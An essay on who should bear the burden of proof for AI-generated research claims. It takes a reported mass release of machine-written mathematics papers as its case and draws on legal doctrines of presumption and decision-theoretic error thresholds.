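# Who should bear the burden of proof for research claims made by AI systems

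## AI-written research and the people who have to check it

AI systems now write research papers in which they prove theorems, analyse data and report on experiments they ran themselves. They produce these papers faster than people can check them. A reader can rely on such a paper until someone finds a mistake, or set it aside until an expert has checked it. A rule about the burden of proof determines which of these is the default, and who must show that a particular paper should be treated differently. Courts have had such rules for centuries, but science has mostly relied on habits that formed when a proof took far longer to write than to check. Those habits came under strain on 6 October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts.

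### The release of 6 October 2026

The manuscripts came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. The company began training it on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion with a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other open problems. Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which linked to a public repository of the 722 papers. They are grouped into 372 families, each covering one open problem or a few closely related ones.

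Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports from the repository that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count claims of a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and of special cases for another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot, which Leech and colleagues very roughly guess costs between $100 and $1,000. If they are right, the computing for all 372 cost between $37,000 and $372,000, excluding the failed attempts and a couple of results that needed special treatment.

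Constantin cites a statement by OpenAI to Scientific American that almost every paper took just one AI agent working from one prompt. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent keeps working on a task until it has something to hand in. It breaks the task into parts, looks things up, writes and runs programs, tests its attempts and drops the ones that fail. A research agent starts with a research question and produces a paper. People had a somewhat larger part in the work as recently as February, when OpenAI tried the ten problems of the First Proof challenge. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes researchers sometimes prompting the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, and exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to verify and tidy the drafts.

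Some of the October results are major. The best-known paper runs to 199 pages and concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis, then still open, is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2. The paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where nontrivial zeros could lie. Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about how well fast algorithms can approximate solutions to hard problems.

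Both of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof as code. Mathematicians call translating an ordinary proof into such code formalisation. A small program at the core of Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and existing theorems. Somebody therefore has to supply even the steps that a paper might skip as obvious. The program rejects a proof over a single wrong sign, and it checks page 180 as closely as page 1.

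OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 papers, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. No program had checked the main results of the other 419 in this way. Even for the 300, a reader has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one the paper claims. OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website. The company promised to fix problems quickly and to keep every earlier version of a paper public.

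On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, which is why some sources count 719 papers and others 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised another 14. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, lists the changes: repaired proofs, corrected theorem statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. A spokesperson told reporters that the company corrects what it can, withdraws what it cannot repair, and regards this as an iterative process, as with any research manuscript.

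Seventeen papers out of 722 is about 2.4%, and Leech and colleagues call repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics. But the figure covers only errors found in the first few days, too little time for anyone to read all the papers, so it should not be read as an error rate. Some of the 14 changes were also too small to really count as errors. Nobody knew how many of the remaining papers were wrong.

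### How mathematicians took it

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, found mathematicians split between excitement and alarm. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that if a human had proved the zeta result, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (the Fields Medal is the most famous prize in mathematics). Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford pointed out that the proofs use existing techniques in ingenious ways. Signal Desk sees this as good news because it suggests that more open problems are within reach than experts had thought.

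The most hostile response came from the Association for Human Mathematics, a voluntary group of professional mathematicians who want to protect the subject from AI. It called the release a display of power rather than of scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reshared the statement. Many people mocked one sentence in it, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of new identities. Aaronson objects to treating new theorems as an imposition, not to the idea that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

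The joking comparison with Ramanujan leaves out the scale of the problem, because Hardy had only one correspondent. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that a mathematician in October 2026 could read work that may be incorrect, wait for others to read it, or wait for a formal version. The work was often unpleasant to read, too. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems in the release and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

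He meant peer review, the ordinary way of checking research. An author sends a manuscript to a journal. If the editor thinks it is worth reviewing, they send it to a few experts, called referees, who are usually unpaid and report on whether it is correct, new and interesting. The editor then accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it. Lee notes that this can take years for a long technical paper, so three hours of machine time can create a refereeing job that lasts years. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were preprints, papers that an author makes public before any referee has approved them.

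Lee also gave ChatGPT one of the high-profile papers, and it described the paper as "a serious hallucination" in need of a complete expert audit. This illustrates the difficulty but isn't much evidence about the paper, because ChatGPT's verdict is another AI-generated claim that somebody would have to check.

Other critics said more about what OpenAI withheld. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that outsiders know nothing about the procedure, the training or the failure rate, and that such a report "would never pass peer review". Marcus is half right about the failure rate. Readers can use the figure of 4,000 attempts to work out how often the model produced something that OpenAI published, but not how often what it published is false, which is the number that matters to anyone thinking of using one of the papers. TechSpot's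 *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI had also turned down a request from a group of mathematicians it consults to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

Not much of this criticism alleges that the theorems are false. Most of it is about who now has to find out.

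### Producer, checker and relying party

This report distinguishes three roles. The producer is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and releases its claims, in this case OpenAI. The model wrote the papers, but OpenAI chose the problems, decided what to publish and when, and can withdraw a paper. A checker is a person or program that examines whether a claim is correct, such as a referee, an auditor, Hassett reading a manuscript, or Lean. The relying party is whoever builds on the claim or acts on it, such as a number theorist who wants to use the new bound on the zeros of the zeta function in her own proof.

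One party can play several of these roles. Under Buzzard's three choices, a relying party must either become a checker or wait for one. OpenAI played all three roles in October. It produced the papers and supplied the Lean versions, and some of its papers relied on others in the same release, so one sign error invalidated three manuscripts.

AI-written research needs checking even when its producer is confident in it, as OpenAI's experience in February illustrates. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in problems of this kind "is hard to establish without expert review". After experts had given feedback, the company said that at least five of its ten attempts were likely correct. Experts judged another attempt, which OpenAI had been confident about, to be wrong. Specialists can go through ten proofs one at a time, but the verification burden, meaning the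 work and expense of checking and the duty to bear them, is far greater with 722.

### What one can do with an unverified claim

Whether an unchecked paper is a problem depends largely on how people use it. Reading it is the least harmful use. A reader who spends a week on a false proof loses that time but may still get an idea from it. The loss is small for each person but adds up across a profession, particularly when the papers are as hard to follow as Hassett and Lee's colleague found them.

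Publishing an unchecked claim presents it to readers who did not choose to take the risk and who may assume that somebody has checked it. OpenAI published its theorems with a warning and a public version history, which lowers the risk for anyone who reads the warning. But the warning may be lost when someone copies a list of theorems from the repository into a news story or a bibliography.

One can also build on a claim by using it as a step in further work, but any error in it can then carry over into that work. One of the most striking papers in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether an equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The new paper extends the answer to fractions in 62 pages. Leech and colleagues, writing on 10 October, point out that its argument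 depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. Suppose that the argument and each of the two results has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is then 0.95³, or about 86%. For a theorem that needs ten such papers, it falls to about 60%. These numbers are only for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones, and errors by one model may well not be independent. The zeta paper, which four other papers in the release cite, is a much better foundation because it has a Lean proof with a nine-line statement and outsiders have repeated the check.

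Finally, people can act on a claim by prescribing a drug, opening a bridge or switching on a system. Hardly anyone can do that with the October papers. Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of them, though he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas. This makes mathematics a fairly safe place to try out rules for machine-made research, because a false theorem wastes time and perhaps spoils a thesis, but its author can retract it.

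AI agents have begun to do some alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Suppose an agent runs a series of experiments and reports that a certain way of training stops a model from deceiving its users. A proof assistant such as Lean can't verify this finding, because it is a claim about how a system will behave and not a deduction from axioms. A company might release a powerful model partly on the strength of the report. If the finding is wrong, withdrawing the paper later won't undo what the model has done in the meantime.

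### Three questions

The first question about any such claim is who checks it. By October, a program had checked the main results of 300 papers, and the rest were left to mathematicians who were interested enough in a problem to read the paper. OpenAI has promised more formal proofs and funding for workshops and conferences on the major results. Two separate questions are whether OpenAI should have checked more before publishing and whether it or the mathematicians could do the checking more easily.

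Some of the papers will remain unchecked for a long time, perhaps forever. A doctoral student might find that one of the 419 unformalised manuscripts contains the lemma she needs. If she is allowed to use it, she bears the risk that it is false. If the rules forbid it, a lemma that is probably true goes unused, and she loses months proving it again or checking it herself.

OpenAI's policy is to correct or withdraw the paper if errors are found later. The policy does not settle who should tell people who have already used the paper, or what the producer owes someone who based a year's work on it in good faith.

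## What a burden of proof is

A mathematician who says that the burden of proof is on OpenAI might mean that OpenAI has to put forward some evidence for a theorem before anyone needs to consider it. Lawyers call this duty the burden of production. She might instead mean that if people have considered the evidence and still can't tell whether the theorem is true, they should not rely on it. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion, and the side that bears it loses when the evidence does not settle the matter.

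### Production and persuasion

In a jury trial, the judge enforces the burden of production. If a party offers too little evidence on a point it has to prove, the judge rules against that party on the point and the jury never considers it. The burden of persuasion matters only if the jurors have heard all the evidence and still cannot decide.

Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, borrow an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A owns property and wants M to invest in it. B wants M to keep his money. M will invest only if he is convinced he will make a profit. If nobody says anything, M does nothing and B gets what he wants, so the burden of persuasion is on A. Wigmore called this burden the "risk of nonpersuasion".

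B still takes a risk if he stays silent, because he doesn't know how little it would take to convince M. Suppose A cites a town planner who expects prices in the area to rise. No rule obliges B to answer, but he would be wise to, perhaps by pointing out that the planner is A's brother-in-law. Legal writers call this practical pressure to reply the tactical burden. It shifts between A and B as they argue, while the burden of persuasion stays with A.

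OpenAI is in A's position when it offers number theorists a proof about the zeta function. By adding a Lean version of the proof, it passed the tactical burden to anyone who still doubts the theorem. They now have to say what is wrong, for instance that the nine-line Lean statement differs slightly from the theorem in the paper.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Neither burden settles how much evidence is enough. That depends on the standard of proof, and American courts mostly use one of three. In an ordinary suit over money, the plaintiff needs a preponderance of the evidence, enough to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The third standard, clear and convincing evidence, lies between these two. Some courts require it for accusations of fraud, because the defendant could lose their reputation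 as well as money.

The US Supreme Court explained how it chooses among standards of proof in *Addington v. Texas*. Frank Addington's mother had asked Texas to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit him, while he argued for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Chief Justice Burger (1979) writes that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Under a preponderance standard, the two sides share that risk about equally, which is acceptable when both stand to lose only money. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Burger concluded that a preponderance was too low in this case because Addington stood to lose far more from a mistake than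 Texas did.

But he did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If a hospital holds someone by mistake, doctors keep observing him and his family keeps asking about him, which gives them chances to correct the mistake. Mistakenly releasing someone who badly needs treatment is also harmful. And psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that Texas might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both ill and likely to be dangerous. The Court therefore required clear and convincing evidence and left states free to set a higher standard. *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021) notes that some courts do so because of the stigma of mental illness or the loss of liberty.

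Burger acknowledged that no one knew much about how the standards affect juries. He had found no study that compared all three, and he suspected that people understand the difference between the highest and lowest standards better than they understand the middle one.

Two of his reasons matter for research. A standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and a lower standard is easier to defend when people can correct mistakes later. In Addington's case, both reasons favoured a standard lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. They conflict when a company relies on an AI agent's experiments to release a powerful model, since the finding may be impossible to prove to a high standard and the mistake impossible to undo. The right standard then depends on how bad each kind of error would be, and decision theorists can express this relationship as a formula.

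### Presumptions

A presumption is a rule that treats something as true unless someone brings evidence against it. In court, a party usually has to prove a simpler fact before the presumption applies. If a woman shows that nobody has heard from her husband for seven years, the court presumes that he is dead, even if no body has been found. English courts have also presumed that computers work properly.

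These presumptions are rebuttable, meaning the other side may try to disprove them. Lawyers also speak of conclusive presumptions, which no evidence can overturn, such as the old common-law rule that a child under seven cannot commit a crime. A conclusive presumption is really a rule of law about which facts matter. A journal would apply one if it accepted every theorem with a Lean proof and refused to hear objections, even to the wording of the Lean statement.

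*Presumptions Under Arizona Law* (Broadfoot, 1993) lists four reasons for having presumptions, taken from the Harvard law professor Edmund Morgan. Some presumptions are convenient. If a couple die in the same accident and nobody can know who died first, a court can presume that they died together and get on with the case. Others rest on probability, such as the presumption that a properly posted letter arrived, since such letters nearly always do. Some serve a social purpose, such as the presumption that a child born during a marriage is a child of that marriage. Others exist because one side has better access to the evidence. If several carriers handle a package and it arrives broken, courts presume that the last carrier broke it, because the carrier could inspect the package on the way and the customer could not.

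Morgan's reasons favour different sides when the dispute is over an AI-written paper. OpenAI is like the carrier because it knows what its model tried, and where and how often the model failed, while readers mostly don't. That is a reason to presume against OpenAI. But if a model's papers nearly always turn out to be right, they are like letters in the post, and a reader could reasonably presume that the next one is right too.

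Lawyers broadly agree that a presumption obliges the other side to produce some evidence, but they have argued for more than a century about what happens once the other side has done so. James Bradley Thayer held that the presumption then vanishes, a view known as the "bursting bubble" theory. Suppose a witness heard the missing husband say he meant to stay away for ten years. On Thayer's view, the jury simply weighs the seven years of silence against the remark. Morgan thought a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion. On his view, whoever says the husband is alive has to convince the jury, and if the jurors can't decide, they must treat him as dead.

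Broadfoot illustrates Morgan's worry with *McIver v. Schwartz*, a Rhode Island case from 1929. An employee driving his employer's car had damaged the plaintiff's property. The law presumed that the employee was driving on the employer's business, which would make the employer liable. The employer testified that the employee wasn't, and offered no other evidence. Neither the judge nor the jury believed him, and the plaintiff won. The state's supreme court set the verdict aside because the testimony, even though it was disbelieved, had burst the presumption, and the plaintiff had no other evidence on that point. Broadfoot adds that such cases are uncommon, which critics have held against Morgan's theory.

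The same argument arose over the Federal Rules of Evidence. According to the notes to Rule 301, the Supreme Court's draft followed Morgan. The House of Representatives wanted juries to treat the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate objected, citing a committee's remark that "Presumptions are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence". The Senate's version became law in 1975. Under it, a presumption moves the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. This is close to Thayer's view, except that even after the other side has answered, the judge may tell the jury that it can infer the presumed fact from the facts behind it. For example, the jury could still treat seven years of silence as some evidence that a man is dead.

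### One error in 722 papers

Suppose mathematicians had agreed to presume that papers from OpenAI's model were correct, and somebody then found the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. Would readers still be entitled to rely on the other 719?

It depends partly on what they had presumed. They might have presumed that the model's method is reliable, and trusted every paper for that reason. A sign error is evidence against the method, so on a strict reading of Thayer the presumption disappears, and all 719 papers lose its protection at once. On Morgan's view, a critic would have to persuade people that the method is unreliable, and three bad papers, about 0.4% of the release, wouldn't be nearly enough.

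Alternatively, each paper might have its own presumption, which would make Thayer's theory much more favourable to OpenAI. The three withdrawn papers would lose their presumption, as would any paper that depends on them. The rest would keep theirs, because a wrong sign in one proof hardly shows that an unrelated proof is wrong. Morgan's theory is more favourable still. A reader who suspects one of the 719 remaining papers has to show that it is more likely wrong than right. If she hasn't read it and has only the record of the release to go on, she would need to know of errors in more than half of all the released papers, or at least 362.

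The best of these options is probably a separate presumption for each paper that gives way to a specific objection, which is roughly what Rule 301 would produce. If one error discredited the whole release, a critic could defeat hundreds of sound proofs by finding one bad one, and a producer would have good reason to hide its corrections. At the other extreme, Morgan's rule would protect papers mainly because they are hard to read. With separate presumptions, an error in one paper would still count as evidence against the others, particularly those that use a similar construction.

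Such a rule has the same weakness as the one in *McIver*, and AI makes it worse. When Melissa Lee showed ChatGPT a paper, it dismissed the paper. If any objection can defeat a presumption, that dismissal might be enough, and a chatbot could produce hundreds more like it the same day. A sensible version would require the objector to identify a step that fails. Judges do something similar when they ask whether evidence could support a finding at all, before a jury decides whether to believe it.

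### Burdens outside the courtroom

Most arguments about research have no judge. Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop, did more than any other writer to bring the vocabulary of burdens into ordinary argument. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836), he defines a presumption as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a position stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He insists that this is different from judging the position probable. Courts, for example, presume that a prisoner is innocent without supposing that most prisoners are. Whately compares a person with a presumption on their side to troops in a fortress, who could win by staying inside but may lose if they march out and fight in the open.

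Whately finds a presumption in favour of every existing institution, because change isn't good in itself and whoever wants it should give a reason. He finds another against anything paradoxical, by which he means contrary to prevailing opinion. Both would support a mathematician who wants to keep unrefereed machine proofs out of the literature. But Whately also thinks every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. OpenAI could use that argument against a rule forbidding the use of unchecked papers.

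*A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) criticizes Whately for leaving such conflicts to common sense. It also reports an older and more damaging objection by the philosopher Alfred Sidgwick, that a court has the authority to assign burdens but nobody has it in ordinary argument. If a person ignores a burden there, the only consequence is that the claim stays untested and the audience unconvinced. This objection fits the situation in October 2026 quite well, because a journal can set a burden for its own authors but no one can set one for mathematics as a whole.

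Later theorists looked for the rules in the structure of a conversation. Nicholas Rescher, as summarised by Godden and Walton, distinguishes two burdens. The first stays with whoever opens with a claim. The second is the burden of replying once the other side has made a decent case, and it moves back and forth. He also gives the presumption to the most plausible of the rival positions, and counts the authority of a source towards plausibility. On that view, a good record could give a model's claims a presumption in their favour.

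Douglas Walton treats a presumption as a request. One speaker puts forward a statement without proving it, and the listener may reject it and say why. If the listener doesn't, both have to accept the statement for the time being. The listener can withdraw that acceptance later if new evidence turns up or the case proves to be exceptional, but has to let the statement stand long enough for the first speaker to use it. This describes everyday work between two colleagues well, but it doesn't fit the release of 722 papers in a day. A lack of objections counts as agreement only if the listener had a real chance to object, and nobody has had that chance until someone has read the manuscript.

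The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that the legal idea should be applied outside court. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold of proof and a rule for cases that fall short. People in a discussion are often only trying to work out how confident to be. A number theorist can be 80% sure of a lemma and raise that to 90% after a conversation without ever asking who had the burden of proof. On this approach, what looks like a burden is explained by how probable the claim is and what is at stake if someone acts on it.

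Walton and Macagno reply that in both ordinary persuasion and trials, somebody has to establish an overall point, and each move along the way carries a smaller burden of its own. They think we need the overall burden to explain why arguments such as "I am right because you can't prove me wrong" are fallacies.

Hahn and Oaksford seem right about reading, which requires only a degree of confidence. They are less convincing about publishing, because the number theorist must then either use the lemma or leave it out. She may be able to decide from the probabilities and stakes, but these don't determine who should investigate further. Two people who agree that a lemma is 80% likely to be true can still disagree about that.

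### Whoever asserts must prove

Many people would settle the question with the rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. Courts use a version of this rule. According to *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, the Michigan Supreme Court has said that a party who alleges a fact should suffer the consequences of failing to prove it. Bodlović (2020) describes a milder duty in ordinary argument, which is to support a position once somebody challenges it.

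The slogan works well against people who assert something without evidence. OpenAI offered 722 manuscripts, and the dispute is over whether they are good enough. A critic who says a proof is wrong is also asserting something. If neither side can make its case, both claims count as unproved under the slogan, and a reader still doesn't know whether she may use the theorem. A producer can also reduce its burden by asserting less. A company that says "here is a proof, which may be wrong" has hardly asserted the theorem. OpenAI's warning about its unformalised results is honest and useful, but it would be strange if OpenAI could make readers responsible for all the checking by putting a sentence in a repository.

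Some negative claims can be proved in mathematics, such as the 1970 result on Hilbert's tenth problem. But a company that says its model never deceives users can't test every conversation the model might have. Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. One remedy is to reverse the burden, so that anyone who thinks the model deceives people has to produce an example.

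A single example would be enough, but a company that holds all the records could then win because nobody else was able to examine them. In *Addington*, Burger handled a similar difficulty better by leaving the burden on Texas but declining to set a standard that it might never meet. The equivalent here would be to make the company show that it searched for deception in a way that would probably have found it.

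The slogan also assumes that the one who asserts can bear a duty. An AI model can write "we prove that", but it has no job or savings to lose if the proof fails. Fred Kauffeld, another theorist whom Godden and Walton discuss, thinks that we are often entitled to presume something because somebody would face blame, regret or punishment if it weren't so. A reader who trusts a colleague's lemma is partly relying on the colleague's fear of embarrassment. With a machine-written lemma, only the producer can face such consequences. The producer chose to release the paper and can withdraw it or compensate people.

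Making the producer responsible doesn't make the lemma true. Godden and Walton imagine a soldier whose duty is to raise the flag at dawn but who tends to oversleep. We are entitled to expect him to raise it, even though we would be foolish to bet that he will. A company's promise to stand behind its papers is also worth having, but it is evidence that the papers are correct only to the extent that it makes the company more careful.

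If someone posts a machine-written proof anonymously, there may be nobody who can be held responsible for defending it. Readers can still refuse to rely on it until they see better evidence. A claim can therefore lose by default even when nobody has a duty to defend it, but checking the claim requires someone to do the work.

### One manuscript and one reader

The doctoral student in the earlier example needs a lemma from an unchecked manuscript for her thesis, and one of her examiners has doubts.

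Suppose every burden is on OpenAI. Before the student or the examiner spends any time on the manuscript, OpenAI has to produce a complete proof and a list of the other results it depends on. It also has to pay for the check, by formalising the lemma or hiring a specialist to read it. If the specialist is unsure, the lemma stays out of the thesis. This is default scepticism, the rule that nobody may rely on a machine-generated finding until someone has verified it.

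If readers bear every burden, the student may use the lemma from the day OpenAI posts it. This is default trust, the rule that people may rely on a machine-generated finding until someone gives a reason to doubt it. An examiner who wants the lemma removed has to raise a specific objection before anyone needs to reply. He or the student has to do the checking, which might take weeks. If they still can't tell whether the disputed step is sound, the lemma stays in, because the examiner had to show that it was wrong.

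Rules can assign these burdens to different people. At a journal, the author bears the burden of persuasion, since an editor who can't tell whether a proof is right will normally reject it, but unpaid referees bear much of the verification burden. Conversely, a preprint server could let every paper stand until someone shows it is wrong, but charge the producer for an independent check whenever a reader asks for one.

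A producer who loses by default has a reason to pay for a check only if losing would matter to them. The manuscript was probably cheap to make, so OpenAI could leave it unchecked, let everyone treat it as unproved, and lose very little, while the student would lose months.

Wexler and Effron's *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action* states that every burden the law assigns to one side benefits the other. That may be true of two litigants, but the student isn't OpenAI's opponent. She would like the lemma to be right, so if OpenAI loses by default, she loses too. Unless somebody else has to pay for checking the lemma, she will probably end up checking it herself.

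## How the cost of each kind of error sets the default

The doctoral student who needs a lemma from an unchecked manuscript can make a false acceptance, by using the lemma when it is false, or a false rejection, by leaving it out when it is true. Suppose a longer route that avoids the lemma would add 20 days to her thesis. If she uses the lemma and it is false, she will have to rebuild a chapter and will end up 100 days worse off than if she had taken the longer route. Based on the model's record, she thinks the lemma is 90% likely to be true.

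### The threshold

If she uses the lemma, she has a 10% chance of losing 100 days, an average loss of 10 days. If she takes the longer route, she has a 90% chance of wasting 20 days, an average loss of 18 days. The 20 days are not wasted if the lemma is false, because she would have needed them anyway. Using the lemma has the lower average loss, so she should use it.

To turn this into a general rule, let p be the probability that a claim is correct, A the cost of false acceptance and R the cost of false rejection. Accepting the claim loses (1 − p)A on average, and rejecting it loses pR. Accepting is better when

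(1 − p)A < pR, which is the same as p > A / (A + R).

The student's threshold is 100/120, or about 83%. The lemma has to be at least five times as likely to be right as wrong, because a false acceptance would be five times as bad for her as a false rejection.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a result's importance multiplies both costs by ten, the threshold stays the same, although people often say that important results need stronger evidence. Kaplow (2012) makes the same point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*: when the crime is serious, a wrongful acquittal is worse too. The threshold can also be very low. Suppose a mathematician could spend five days trying an idea from a dubious paper, and would save a net 45 days if it worked. She should try it if the chance that it works is above 10%.

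### Kaplan's rule and Blackstone's ratio

Legal scholars have argued about this rule since 1968, when the law professor John Kaplan applied it to trials. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of teaching notes on his article, gives his condition for conviction as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di). P is the probability of guilt, Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by Di gives Di/(Di + Dg), which is the student's formula with different letters. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, the preponderance standard.

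The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, reaches the same figure from the length of a prison sentence. He treats a wrongful conviction as worse the more undeserved punishment it brings, and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad whatever the sentence. If every three years in prison adds one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder makes the wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. On his account the threshold can never fall below one half, because some undeserved punishment is always worse than none. In research the threshold can be lower, because missing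 a good idea can easily be worse than trying a bad one.

Applying the 91% threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the threshold could produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell. The same is true of research papers. Suppose readers apply a 91% threshold to 1,000 papers that each have a 95% chance of being right. They accept all of them, including about 50 that are wrong, and make no false rejections. If each paper had a 90% chance instead, they would reject all of them, including about 900 that are right.

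Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer offers a ratio that is hard to defend. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) reviews the justifications for the principle and finds none of them fully persuasive. A field setting a default for machine-written papers would do better to estimate the harm from its own errors than to borrow a ratio from criminal law.

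In *Trial by Mathematics*, a well-known attack on the use of such methods in court, Tribe argued that they conflict too much with other values that trials serve. He expected that if anyone used a model like Kaplan's, it would be a lawmaker setting standards for the whole system, not a jury deciding one case. His objection is less of a problem for research, where a default is a general rule anyway. For example, a mathematics department has to decide what its students may cite before it knows which lemma they will want.

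### Checking as a third option

The student could also check the lemma before deciding whether to use it. If the check is always correct, she would use the lemma only when it is true, so she would lose only the time the check takes. Without a check, her best option is to use the lemma and lose 10 days on average, so checking is better if it takes less than 10 days.

Now suppose an engineer wants the same lemma for an argument that an encryption scheme is secure. Doing without it would also take him 20 extra days, but if he relies on it and it is false, the repairs will take 10,000 days of work.

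| | Student | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of using a false lemma | 100 days | 10,000 days |
| Cost of leaving out a true one | 20 days | 20 days |
| Average loss from using it, at p = 0.9 | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| Average loss from leaving it out, at p = 0.9 | 18 days | 18 days |
| Most that a perfect check is worth | 10 days | 18 days |
| Threshold for using it unchecked rather than leaving it out | 83% | 99.8% |

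The student is better off trusting the lemma by default and the engineer is better off being sceptical of it, even though they agree on how likely it is to be right.

A false acceptance would harm the engineer a hundred times as much as the student, but a check is worth less than twice as much to him, because he can drop the lemma and lose only 18 days on average. If a check takes 30 days, the student will use the lemma unchecked, the engineer will drop it, and nobody will find out whether it is true. High stakes are a good reason for scepticism, but they lead to a check only when the claim is also valuable enough to justify one.

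The default matters much less when checks are quick. If a check takes five days, the student should check any lemma she thinks is between 25% and 95% likely to be right, leave out any that is less likely, and use any that is more likely without checking it. For the engineer, the range is 25% to 99.95%. The default then matters only for claims outside these ranges.

A real check can miss errors. Suppose it passes every true lemma but also one false lemma in ten. If the student's lemma passes, the chance that it is right rises from 90% to about 99%, which is more than she needs. The engineer needs 99.8%, so he should leave the lemma out even if it passes. Since the check can't change his decision, it is of no use to him even if it's free.

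### Producers respond to the threshold

What readers will accept can affect p, because it partly determines what producers choose to release. The formula leaves this out by treating p as something readers can estimate but not affect.

Kaplow raises a version of this objection against the usual view of burdens of proof. In his model, some people have an opportunity to do something harmful, and others to do something harmless that looks similar. Each goes ahead if the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone notices, times the chance that a tribunal rules against them, times the size of the penalty. A lower standard of proof deters some harmful acts but also some harmless ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of a lawsuit. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it would deter and how much those acts matter. These quantities have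 very little to do with whether a particular defendant is more likely guilty than not.

A stricter standard of proof can even lead courts to punish more innocent people. It can weaken deterrence and so increase crime. If the police investigate only after a crime, more crimes mean more investigations and more chances to blame the wrong person.

Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, gives an example of how changing the standard might backfire. The philosopher Larry Laudan had proposed that juries should need less proof to convict serial felons, because letting one go free does more harm than letting a first offender go. His proposal follows directly from Kaplan's rule. Koppl replies that if past felons become easier to convict, the police will have more reason to pin unsolved crimes on them.

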